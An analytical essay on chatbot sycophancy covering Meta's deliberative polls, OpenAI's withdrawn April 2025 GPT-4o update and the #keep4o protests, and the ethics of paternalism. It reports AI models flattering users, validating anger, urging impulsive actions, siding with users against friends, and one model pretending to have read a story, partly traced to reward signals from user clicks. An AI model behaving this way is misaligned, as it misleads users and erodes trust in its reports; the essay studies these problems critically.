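The people who ranked answers for OpenAI or voted on rules for Anthropic had little chance to hear arguments against their first reactions. James Fishkin, a political scientist who directs the Stanford lab behind Meta's polls, developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to give participants that chance. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes the aim as learning what people would think under "good conditions".

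Suppose most people first think a chatbot should be kind and stay out of a quarrel over a birthday. After reading about the effects of flattery and listening to someone who lost a friend over a similar quarrel, some might change their minds. Others might keep their view but have better reasons for it. Fishkin's lab treats both results as considered judgments, so a poll can be informative even if nobody changes their mind.

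Only the sample attends the weekend, so the result is a claim about what the public would think if everyone had attended. It holds only if the sample resembles the population, the briefing is fair, and participants who change their minds do so because of the reasons they hear, not because of pressure from the group.

The lab has run more than 150 of these polls. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reviews the evidence and reports that average opinion often shifts substantially and that participants learn relevant facts. Opposing camps can also move closer on complex policy questions, though not on issues that mainly symbolize identity. According to the news site Democracy Technologies, deliberative polling helped bring about constitutional changes in Mongolia.

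### The objection that groups drift to extremes

The best-known objection to group discussion comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued in *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002) that groups tend to end up with a more extreme version of the view their members already leaned toward. One cause is that members mostly hear arguments for that view. If ten people mildly favor reassuring the user in the birthday quarrel, they will mostly think of reasons for reassurance, and each will hear several new ones. The other cause is that people who want the group's approval may adopt its apparent view or go a little further.

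Defenders of deliberative polling reply that its design counters both causes. The briefing includes arguments against each proposal, even ones nobody in the room would have thought of, and the experts disagree with one another. Organizers mix people at random and give quieter members a chance to speak. Participants don't have to reach a consensus or convince anyone, and they record their final opinions individually. Sunstein acknowledged that Fishkin's groups did not consistently polarize, and suggested that features like these could explain why.

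Four large American polls support this reply. Hewitt and colleagues found that participants' opinions became less spread out, with the standard deviation falling by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points.

However, opinions can still drift when their spread narrows. If nearly everyone starts with the same leaning, randomly mixed groups will share it, and they could all move further in that direction while their members come to agree more. A preference for comforting answers could be such a leaning, since it has no obvious connection to political party. The main protection would then be the briefing, which can only help if the organizers know the drawbacks of comforting answers and include them.

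### How Meta's 2023 forum worked

To recruit for the October 2023 forum, the polling company YouGov surveyed more than 16,000 members of its online panels in the four countries. About a third were interested in taking part. The organizers invited 3,974 of them to deliberate, and 1,545 (39%) did. They set aside another 1,502 as controls, of whom 1,108 (74%) completed both questionnaires.

Chang and colleagues weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, and think they generalize to each country's population. But this weighting can't correct for curiosity about AI, which probably made people more likely to volunteer. The controls had also volunteered, so comparing participants with them is fairer than comparing participants with the whole public. At the start, the two groups gave similar ratings in three countries. In Germany they differed significantly on 13 of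 36 proposals, although they were usually on the same side.

Participants received a 50-page information pack and attended two online sessions of about three hours each. They talked in groups of roughly 8 to 12, then questioned a panel of six experts. Software moderated the groups instead of a person. It queued speakers, limited each turn to 45 seconds and prompted people who had not spoken.

An observer from Democracy Technologies saw real exchanges and awkward ones. In a discussion of romantic relationships with chatbots, one participant called the idea creepy but said it might do less harm than prostitution. Other participants kept their cameras off and said nothing, and groups sometimes sat in silence because speakers didn't realize they could end their turn early.

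Participants learned something, but many still had large gaps. The share who could say what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" rose from 39.5% to 60.0% in Germany and from 34.0% to 49.6% in the United States. In Brazil it reached only 32.7%. None of the five knowledge questions was specifically about flattery, so participants could have left better informed about false statements than about undeserved agreement.

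### What changed beyond the control group

To isolate the effect of discussion, Chang and colleagues subtracted the change in the control group's average rating from the change in the participants' average. The table shows this calculation for the proposal that chatbots should use emotional cues to offer support if the user knows. Ratings ran from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

| Country | In favor before | In favor after | Change in participants' rating | Change in controls' rating | Difference |
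|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 64.1% | 68.0% | +0.48 | +0.49 | −0.01 |
| Germany | 67.0% | 76.3% | +0.40 | −0.22 | +0.62 (significant) |
| Spain | 57.8% | 69.2% | +0.70 | +0.09 | +0.61 (significant) |
| United States | 54.8% | 61.3% | +0.12 | −0.03 | +0.15 |

Support rose in all four countries, but the rise is clearly attributable to discussion only in Germany and Spain. In Brazil, support rose just as much among people who did not deliberate as among those who did. In Germany, about a third of the difference between these two groups comes from a small fall in support among those who did not deliberate.

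The American figures also show how support can rise without opponents changing their minds. Over the weekend, the share in favor grew by 6.5 points and the share opposed grew by 1.1, while the share who answered "don't know" fell by 4.7 points and the share in the middle fell by 2.9. Discussion seems to have helped undecided Americans form an opinion, mostly in favor.

The next table lists other results related to companionship, comfort and reliance on AI. The last column shows where participants' average ratings moved significantly more than the controls' did.

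| Position | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Change beyond controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against making chatbots as human-like as possible without informing users | 53.6% → 64.2% | 71.1% → 79.3% | 67.0% → 70.7% | 60.9% → 71.0% | Brazil only |
| For limiting chatbots to friendly companionship, without romance | 72.5% → 78.2% | 77.7% → 77.8% | 69.5% → 76.6% | 67.6% → 72.8% | Germany only, where the average rating fell |
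| For drawing out users' deepest feelings to support them, if they know | 63.6% → 71.2% | 55.5% → 56.2% | 57.9% → 66.3% | 56.9% → 56.4% | None |
| For using past conversations without informing users | 41.6% → 30.2% | 33.7% → 24.7% | 44.9% → 37.9% | 43.7% → 34.0% | Brazil, Spain and the United States |
| Agree that students will lose the ability to think critically | 59.9% → 52.8% | 60.8% → 58.9% | 69.2% → 64.8% | 63.0% → 62.3% | Not compared |

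Opposition to covertly human-like chatbots rose in every country, but the German control group also became significantly more opposed. On friendly companionship, German participants started at 8.23, well above the controls at 7.59. They later fell to 7.94, but some of that drop may just reflect the tendency of unusually high ratings to fall when people answer again. Large majorities in every country still wanted the limit after deliberating.

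The fall in worry about critical thinking is the weakest of these results. Chang and colleagues did not mark it as statistically significant in any country or compare it with the controls, and in the United States the fall was less than one point. Agreement that people will feel less lonely with chatbots rose significantly in Germany, Spain and the United States, by between 5.7 and 10.6 points, but they did not compare this rise with the controls either. Neither result is good evidence that discussion made people complacent about relying on AI.

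Discussion had its most consistent effects on opinions about consent and control over data. Participants in three countries turned against the secret use of past conversations more than controls did. They also became more favorable to using past conversations if users know about it and can delete them. Across all 36 proposals and four countries, 30 of the 144 comparisons with controls were statistically significant. Chance would produce about seven, so discussion evidently changed some opinions, though in most cases it had no measurable effect.

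Some of the changes fit Sunstein's prediction. In all four countries, average ratings of emotional cues started above the midpoint and rose, while ratings of covertly human-like chatbots started below it and fell. But good arguments could have had the same effect, and other opinions moved against the initial leaning. Spaniards began slightly opposed to human-like chatbots, at 4.80, and ended slightly in favor, at 5.57. Germans became less opposed to romantic relationships with chatbots. National averages also don't show what happened within each small group.

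### The missing choice between comfort and correction

The emotional-cues proposal mentions only a benefit, "the greatest potential support", although participants also saw arguments against it. A warm but candid answer would satisfy the proposal as well as a flattering one would.

Two other proposals concerned unwelcome answers. Between 65.5% and 73.3% of participants in each country agreed after deliberating that chatbots should be "predictable and inoffensive by default". No more than 40.7% thought that a chatbot designed as an assistant should be able to respond in ways, or on topics, that some people might find offensive. Participants probably weren't thinking of honest criticism, because the related proposals contrasted inoffensive answers with "edgy" ones and jokes. The results therefore don't clearly support a developer who wants chatbots to avoid telling users anything that might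 upset them.

The rise in support for emotional cues in Germany and Spain is therefore not evidence that people want flattery, and the forum doesn't show that informed people prefer candor either. It does show that balanced discussion doesn't automatically make people wary of emotionally responsive AI, which matters to anyone who hopes deliberation will protect a public-input process from flattery. Chang and colleagues also report that participants were skeptical of AI replacing human interaction and had mixed opinions about its use in mental health support.

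Participants often approved of a chatbot's behavior only if the user knew what it was doing. This condition protects against concealment better than against flattery, because a user may know that a chatbot adapts to their mood and still be unable to tell whether "you did nothing wrong" is deserved. In the *Science* experiments, people who believed a reply came from an AI were no less swayed by it.

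A few proposals involved someone other than the user. After deliberating, majorities in every country opposed letting people use chatbots to help with their relationships if the other person doesn't know, but majorities accepted it if the other person does. These proposals concerned romantic relationships, and participants may have objected more to deception than to bad advice. Still, they were evidently willing to limit what a chatbot does for its user for the sake of someone outside the conversation.

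Opinions also differed by age and experience with chatbots. Before deliberating, Americans aged 44 and under were about 20 to 40 points more favorable than older Americans to proposals such as allowing romantic relationships with chatbots. Americans who had used chatbots were 20 to 30 points more favorable to some of the same proposals than those who hadn't. Discussion narrowed the gaps slightly. A forum of only chatbot users could therefore reach a different result from one that represents everyone, even if both deliberate.

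### The forums of 2024 and 2025

Meta's next forum on generative AI, in October 2024, brought together 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. They considered 19 proposals about AI agents, which answer questions and also carry out tasks for users. About 1,000 others served as controls, according to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary by CDDRL, the Stanford center that houses Fishkin's lab.

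Participants again supported AI that responds to emotional cues, and wanted to know when it was doing so. Tsoi's *Comparing African Voices on AI* reports that support was highest in Nigeria, at 88.5% if the user knows the AI is responding this way, and lowest in South Africa. Hernandez Marquez's *Exploring AI Perceptions in Turkey* found that men were consistently more favorable than women to proposals on personalization and on how AI interacts with people. CDDRL found no consistent gender difference across the forum as a whole.

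After the 2024 discussions, fewer people agreed that AI will make people feel less lonely, the opposite of the change in 2023. This contrast suggests that discussion doesn't consistently make people more optimistic about AI companionship. Because the two forums took place in different countries, it doesn't show that the public changed its mind between 2023 and 2024.

In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States took part in an industry-wide forum on AI agents, which involved Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants were comfortable with agents doing repetitive or low-risk tasks. They were cautious about medical and financial tasks, but more open to these if users had safeguards such as final approval.

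Participants also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of guessing from language or location. They might likewise want a chatbot to ask whether a user wants comfort or an honest opinion, but none of the forum's published findings concern that choice. Meta held a separate forum with 550 people in the same two countries that month, on privacy and the rules for wearable devices.

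### Who sets the questions

A sponsor can influence a deliberative poll without changing the answers. Meta's generative AI team, its governance team and the Stanford lab chose the topics for the 2023 poll together, and Meta selected the countries. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines projects commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Canning Malkin, who wrote it with Nardine Alnemr, told Democracy Technologies that public bodies often limit what a deliberation can achieve before anyone has chosen the participants or experts. According to the site, private sponsors complicate the problem because companies are not accountable to the public in the way governments are.

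The sponsor's choice of questions matters because a chatbot company could profit if flattered users keep coming back. A company that asks whether AI should offer support, but never whether it should withhold deserved criticism, can win public approval for the behavior that might earn it more.

There is no evidence that Meta avoided the subject on purpose. Few people outside AI research were discussing sycophancy in October 2023. But Meta looks for significant issues that involve difficult trade-offs and affect more than one product, so sycophancy would now be a suitable topic by the company's own criteria.

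As safeguards, the 2023 forum had an advisory committee that vetted the briefing materials and supplied many of the experts. The Stanford lab also published the comparisons with the control group, including those that weakened the evidence for the more striking changes. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, outside groups such as the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology took part in the vetting for the industry-wide forum. Such vetting can make the discussion of a proposal fairer, but it may not add a proposal that the sponsors left out.

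Meta also did not commit in advance to acting on the results of the 2023 forum, and some participants seemed unsure why the company was consulting them. In an essay excerpted by The Living Library, Aviv Ovadya, an advocate of deliberative democracy who had seen Meta's process from the inside, welcomed it as a proof of concept. But Ovadya thought the process would need to be more transparent and give participants more power to be truly democratic.

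### What Meta did with the results

In April 2024, Meta said only that its teams had been reviewing the findings. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, says the forum influenced how Meta's chatbots remember past conversations and how the company notifies users about AI. Meta also says the results helped a design team choose "a more neutral user experience" as the starting point for AI agents.

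That choice is the closest Meta comes to describing an effect on flattery, but the company doesn't explain what "neutral" means. A neutral agent might praise users less or just have a plainer personality. It could also avoid taking sides in the birthday quarrel, withholding needed correction as well as undeserved approval. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened without the agents' instructions or tests from before and after the change.

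Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* lists support for personalized and culturally tailored AI among the main findings and connects them to the company's plans for "personal superintelligence". The summary leaves out the support for responding to emotional cues, which the Stanford lab included in its own list. So there is no public sign that Meta has used either forum to justify a more comforting chatbot. The omission also shows how much a sponsor can influence which results people hear about, even when the full report is public.

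### Whether talking to an AI has the same effect

A conversation with a chatbot costs far less than a weekend forum. If the two changed opinions in the same way, a developer could consult an informed public much more often. Hewitt and colleagues tested part of this idea with 4,088 Americans and six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Each participant rated proposals on one of 12 topics, talked with a chatbot and then rated the proposals again. Three-quarters discussed their assigned topic, for ten minutes on average, and the rest talked about travel as a control. The 65 proposals came from the four American deliberative polls mentioned earlier, including 34 from Meta's 2023 forum.

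Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations. This association was statistically significant for Meta's questions and for those on American politics. It was absent among people who had talked about travel, so the association seems to depend on discussing the issue, not just on using a chatbot or answering the same questions twice.

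The benchmark is rough because only four of 36 ratings in the American part of Meta's forum changed significantly more than the controls' did, so many of the shifts used for comparison may be noise. As Hewitt and colleagues point out, this kind of noise usually hides an association instead of creating one, so the true relationship could be stronger. They also warn that opinions about AI may change too quickly for a 2023 poll to remain a good standard, and that results from Americans may not apply elsewhere.

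Unlike the deliberative polls, the chatbot conversations did not bring opinions closer together. The spread of opinion grew by about 0.1 points, although the difference from the travel group fell just short of statistical significance. The gap between Democrats and Republicans stayed about the same.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason. A person in a mixed group will probably meet someone who disagrees, while a chatbot may supply more arguments for what the user already thinks. They did not test this explanation, which has to be reconciled with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that an ordinary chatbot moved opposed people closer together. Chatbots may moderate a choice about investing money more easily than a view about taxes or voting.

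The six models had similar effects on opinion, even though participants liked some more than others. They found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower on most of these qualities. How much people enjoy a conversation may therefore be a poor guide to how it changes their views, which is another reason not to judge a chatbot by its ratings alone.

Even a close match with deliberation would not prove that a chatbot had informed people well, because it could have moved them in the same direction by flattering them or wearing them down. Its results could also differ from those of a deliberative poll because it gave people better information. Hewitt and colleagues therefore advise developers not to train models to match the polls. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) is more optimistic about using AI to support public discussion, but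 it also calls for research on sycophancy and on how AI systems can challenge people constructively.

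## How users reacted when ChatGPT's manner changed

In 2025, users twice pushed OpenAI to reverse a change to ChatGPT. In April, they complained that an update to the GPT-4o model had made ChatGPT too flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which some users found cold, and their protests led the company to restore the older model for paying customers. These reactions worked as informal votes by people who cared about a product they relied on, unlike people who rank sample answers in a study. But nobody had asked all these users the same question or checked whether they represented anyone else.

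### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models to give answers that score well on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety, consistency with the Model Spec and popularity with users. The April update added a signal based on users' clicks on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

OpenAI considers such clicks useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes this signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose, as an invented example, that the primary signal scores a candid answer to the birthday quarrel 1 point above a flattering one, while users' clicks put the flattering answer 2 points ahead. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the clicks have 20%, the candid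 answer wins by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. With the same scores but weights of 60% and 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points.

OpenAI has not published the real weights, and it called this explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

The combined update also did well before launch. OpenAI's automated tests of its behavior generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one, seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery, and the company had no launch test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response, despite its testers' unease, and a week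 later called that decision "the wrong call".

The update reached all users by Friday, April 25. According to OpenAI, besides praising users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* quotes a user on the company's forum who objected to "absurd, unearned praise" and called it manipulation. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, so the first people to complain were probably reacting to the answers rather than to publicity.

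This is the clearest case outside a laboratory of users rating flattering responses well but later objecting to them. One explanation is that people tire of flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user might enjoy hearing once that their question is brilliant, but find it irritating or suspicious by the tenth time.

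The people who liked the update in the test may not have been the people who complained. OpenAI has not published how many users approved or objected, so a majority may have liked the update or never noticed it. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that most users reject flattery, but better evidence that a developer can't rely on favorable ratings to judge whether a model flatters.

OpenAI drew a similar lesson and promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when A/B tests look good. The company wrote that user feedback is critical, but "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". It also said it was exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's defaults. Its collective alignment study followed that August.

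### The replacement and retirement of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model, and most users lost access to GPT-4o. Protests began within hours, many of them under the hashtag #keep4o on X. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) cites press reports of a student who told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying subscribers. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026).

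The protesters wanted the ordinary GPT-4o, not the version that OpenAI withdrew in April after only a few days. But in OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version was also more sycophantic than GPT-5.

Even after GPT-4o returned, users who chose it did not always get its answers. Wu (2026) reports in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed in September 2025 that the system could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. People who had kept GPT-4o for comfort could therefore lose it when they most wanted comfort. OpenAI described the switching as a way to handle sensitive conversations more safely.

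On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. The company said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and because they preferred its conversational style and warmth. It said this feedback had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. #keep4o posts peaked around the retirement, but OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3.

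The 0.1% figure suggests that few people were attached enough to GPT-4o to keep selecting it. But it probably understates the demand, because people on the free plan couldn't select it. Even a share that small is a lot of people, since 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had reported in April 2025 would be 500,000.

### Why people wanted GPT-4o back

Wu conducted the largest study of the protest, collecting 61,846 #keep4o posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to analyze gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing its removal. The table shows how often each reason appeared in those posts. A post could count toward two reasons.

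| Reason | Share of posts giving a reason | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and an ongoing relationship | 36.7% | Emotional support, feeling safe, companionship, grief |
| Style and quality of answers | 30.6% | Warmth, humor, empathy, creativity, grasp of context |
| Users' rights | 29.2% | Notice, choice, consent, fair treatment |
| No adequate replacement | 28.2% | Specific failings of GPT-5 or other models |
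| Wider social value | 25.2% | Accessibility, equality, responsible AI |
| Personal help and shared history | 11.4% | Established routines, long collaborations |

Agreement and flattery are not on the list because Wu had no category for them. The trust category would include both people who felt safe with GPT-4o because it never criticized them and people who felt safe because it had helped them through an illness. So the study can't show how many protesters wanted flattery. The percentages are also provisional, because an AI model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts, and Wu has so far checked the reasons on only 200 of them, with one human coder.

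Lai's smaller study comes closer to measuring a wish for validation. Two researchers read 1,482 English posts from August 6 to 14, 2025, and one of their ten codes covered users who felt more confident, validated or understood. One researcher applied this code to 9.6% of posts and the other to 4.3%. Even these posts may not be about flattery, because the code also covered respectful answers and a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations.

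Lai reports signs of personal attachment in about 27% of posts and of practical dependence in about 13%. The second group includes posts coded as validation, so the 13% doesn't show how many people missed a work tool. Only 3.7% of posts mentioned productivity or automating tasks.

Some people had named their chatbot and thought it could not survive a change of model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. People can grieve for such a companion whether it flattered them or told them hard truths. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) links the protest to research on grief over lost AI companions, and cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If that is right, the strength of a protest could partly reflect how well a model creates attachment, so a developer should not treat it as a measure of how much good the model does.

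Other users missed GPT-4o for the work it did. A creative professional told OpenAI that losing it without notice was "a huge blow to business". *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, describes a user who wanted GPT-4o back because it was a better critic of fiction. Its critiques were sharp and caught symbolism and irony unprompted. The user complained that GPT-5 pretended to have read a story that it clearly hadn't.

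Users disagreed about which model flattered more. Noshin and colleagues found one Reddit user who said GPT-4o had deluded people into thinking they were geniuses, and another who said GPT-5 "agrees with everything" and had worsened their health anxiety by supplying statistics about illnesses whenever they asked. A mental health practitioner defended GPT-4o, saying it did more than call people wonderful. It might tell someone in difficulty that getting this far was already remarkable, which may be true.

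### A demand for choice

Many protesters objected to how OpenAI had made the change. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote in a post that Lai quotes. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were more likely than others to use the language of rights (27.7% compared with 14.9%), but not clearly more likely to express grief or attachment. Only 31 posts used words such as "forced" or "imposed", but just over half of them also appealed to rights.

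Wu found a similar emphasis in users' demands. Of the posts with a specific demand, 46.3% included a call for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42.1% a request for continued access to GPT-4o, and 19.8% a request for more control over which model to use. Another 20.9% included objections to interference with the model's behavior, including the switching in emotional conversations. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares comments in Japanese and English, even a Japanese user who had cried all morning over the loss of a friend asked only to be able to choose the earlier model again.

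Users who want to keep GPT-4o for themselves do not necessarily think everyone should get a model like it. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-4o available to subscribers who wanted it but kept GPT-5 as the default. The protest is fairly good evidence that some users want a warmer option, but it is poor evidence that the public wants a more flattering default.

### Who took part

The protest shows how much a change can matter to the people it affects, which most surveys and A/B tests miss. Some users said GPT-4o had relieved their depression or anxiety, and people kept posting for months. People may exaggerate in public posts, and nobody has checked these accounts against medical records. They are still a good reason for a developer to give notice and help people adjust, but they don't establish that the model was good for its users overall.

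The protest is very weak evidence of what users in general thought. In Lai's study, ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts. The 6,270 accounts in Wu's data averaged almost ten posts each, and if each belonged to a different person, they would be about one in 80,000 of the weekly users OpenAI reported in April 2025. People who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to post under a hashtag for keeping GPT-4o, and people who didn't care had even less. Likewise, the complaints in April came only from people who had noticed the flattery.

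The feedback also left out people who are affected by a chatbot's advice but don't use it. One Reddit user described people who withdrew from friends trying to help them, because ChatGPT kept assuring them that their friends were the problem. Noshin and colleagues could report this only because a third person happened to describe it. Neither the thumbs-up button nor the hashtag gave those friends a way to respond.

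### Sycophancy and personality settings since GPT-4o

*Egy korszak véget ér*, an October 2026 Hungarian news report from PCWPlus.hu, gives OpenAI's own figures for the drop in sycophancy between GPT-4o and GPT-5. The share of sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% to less than 6% in targeted tests. In early measurements of real use, it fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. The same release led people to call ChatGPT cold. The timing fits the idea that some users missed the flattery, but GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many other ways.

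These figures are OpenAI's measurements of its own model from August 2025. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) give newer scores for how well OpenAI's models follow the whole Model Spec: 72% for GPT-4o, 82% for GPT-5 Instant and 84% for GPT-5.3 Instant. The test's 596 prompts range from obeying instructions to writing style, so a model could improve its score without flattering less. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the answers and also received the highest score, 89%.

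OpenAI's October 2026 safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, has sections on false statements, mental health and deceiving users. A chatbot could do well on all of these related problems and still take the user's side in a quarrel. The best recent evidence on that tendency is Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that even the leading chatbots of September 2026 favored the user's side. Their finding can be consistent with OpenAI's figures, because a model may endorse fewer bad ideas outright and still argue mostly for what the user already thinks.

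Users' impressions remain divided. TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'* reports that some users think ChatGPT flatters as much as ever. The reporter's five attempts to make it do so suggested otherwise, but they were too few and too informal to settle the matter.

Users now have more control over ChatGPT's manner than they did when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. They can choose a base style such as "Friendly" and adjust warmth, enthusiasm and, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the use of emoji. These controls mainly affect tone, so someone who turns down the warmth may get fewer compliments without getting a more candid opinion of how they treated a friend.

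Users can write their own instructions for ChatGPT, as Reddit users in Noshin and colleagues' study did when they told it to challenge them. Komando (2026) says in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* that ChatGPT's tone controls date from December 2025 and that most people have never opened them. If so, most users still get OpenAI's default manner.

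## Is it paternalistic to refuse people the comfort they ask for?

Many of the users who wanted GPT-4o back knew what they liked about it and objected to OpenAI deciding for them. They were in effect accusing the company of paternalism, which means acting for a person's own good by interfering with their choices or withholding what they ask for. The charge is strongest when a developer denies encouragement to an adult who understands what they are asking for. It is weak when a chatbot is merely candid by default, and it fails when the developer is acting to protect somebody else.

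Three versions of the birthday quarrel show the difference. Farah asks whether she was in the right and takes the reply "you did nothing wrong" as an impartial verdict. George knows that chatbots tend to take the user's side, and writes, "I've had an awful day. Don't analyze it, just say something encouraging." Hana wants support for her plan to get even with her friend by telling all their mutual friends that the friend is mentally unstable.

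### What counts as interference

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society may use force or the pressure of public opinion against an adult only to prevent harm to others. A person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". This principle rules out compelling George to reconsider his behavior, but a chatbot that offers an honest opinion leaves him free to ignore it. Mill also wanted people to do much more to promote one another's good, by persuasion instead of force.

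In *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin finds two arguments in Mill against interfering with people for their own good. One is utilitarian, and Dworkin thinks it creates only a presumption against interference, because interfering could sometimes do more good than harm. The other is that free choice is valuable in itself. Dworkin thinks even this argument allows some paternalism, as when Mill denies people the freedom to sell themselves into slavery because they would lose all their later freedom. One evening of reassurance doesn't take away someone's later freedom, but a chatbot that left them unable to make decisions without it would come closer to doing so.

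Dworkin's definition, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, has three conditions. One party acts paternalistically toward another by doing or omitting something if:

- the act or omission interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy;
- the other person has not consented; and
- the only reason for it is a belief that it will benefit that person.

Dworkin counts lying as a clear case of interference, along with threats, imposed requirements and withholding information that someone has a right to. A developer that has its chatbot tell Farah a comforting falsehood for her own good, without her agreement, is therefore itself paternalistic, because it meets all three conditions. If the developer instead allows the falsehood because flattered users come back more often, it isn't paternalistic, but only because it is acting in its own interest rather than hers.

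### The user who doesn't know

Farah asked for a verdict, so giving her an honest one respects her choice. It is harder to say what a developer may do if she seems content with flattery she hasn't noticed, as many users of flattering chatbots seem to be.

Joel Feinberg distinguished soft from hard paternalism. Soft paternalists accept interference only when a person may be acting involuntarily or without knowing the facts. The standard example, from Mill, is someone about to walk onto a damaged bridge. If there is no way to warn them, a soft paternalist would hold them back long enough to find out whether they know about the danger, then let them cross if they still want to. Hard paternalists think it can be right to stop them even if they know.

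The chatbot can tell Farah that it has heard only her side and that an hour's notice was short. This is milder than grabbing her arm, and it gives her the information she needs to choose for herself. On Feinberg's view, the developer should respect her choice if she then says she would still rather hear that the friend overreacted.

Dworkin separates mistakes about means from mistakes about ends. If Farah wants to keep her friend, but flattery makes her less likely to apologize, she is mistaken about the means, and a "weak" paternalist would correct her. If she cares more about winning the quarrel than about keeping the friend, only a "strong" paternalist would override her. A developer usually can't tell from a single message which of these Farah wants, which is a reason to give her the facts and leave the decision to her.

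### The user who asks only for encouragement

Because George has all the relevant information, soft paternalism gives a developer no reason to refuse him. Only a hard paternalist could insist on correcting him for his own good. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) gives two common objections to permitting such paternalism. It may do more harm than good in the long run, and it may violate a right to autonomy even when the results are good. Both apply to George. He knows his own state of mind far better than a developer writing rules for hundreds of millions of people does, and the evening he wants to spend without criticism is his own.

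A developer could reply that declining to say something false is not interference. George is free to think what he likes, call a sympathetic friend or use another chatbot. He has no right to make anyone assert that he did nothing wrong. In a similar example from Dworkin, a father who doubts one child's financial sense leaves that child's share to a sibling to manage. That child had no legal claim to the money, so the father doesn't seem to have interfered with the child's liberty.

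This is a good reply, but it covers only false statements. George asked for encouragement, and a chatbot can truthfully tell him that he sounds worn out, that one bad evening rarely ends a friendship, and that he can deal with it tomorrow. A developer couldn't cite its refusal to lie as a reason to withhold this encouragement, or to have the chatbot add criticism he had asked it to leave out.

The reply also depends on defining paternalism as interference. Seana Shiffrin, in *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000), argues that refusing to help can be paternalistic too, if the refusal substitutes one person's judgment for another's on a matter that is properly the other's to decide. On this view, whether a refusal is paternalistic depends on the developer's reason for it, even though George might get the same answer either way. A company that refuses because it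 won't have its model say false things to anyone is limiting its own conduct, but a company that refuses because it thinks George ought to face what he did is overruling him about his own life.

The honesty argument is also weaker for George than for Farah. Dworkin defines a lie as an assertion that the speaker doesn't believe, made so that the listener will believe it or will think the speaker believes it. Someone who asks for a pep talk isn't necessarily deceived by "you did nothing wrong", just as an audience isn't necessarily deceived by an actor. But George could start to believe it after hearing it often enough, and he may come back the next day wanting a real opinion. True encouragement avoids both problems, so a developer has little to gain by offering him false encouragement.

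### When somebody else bears the cost

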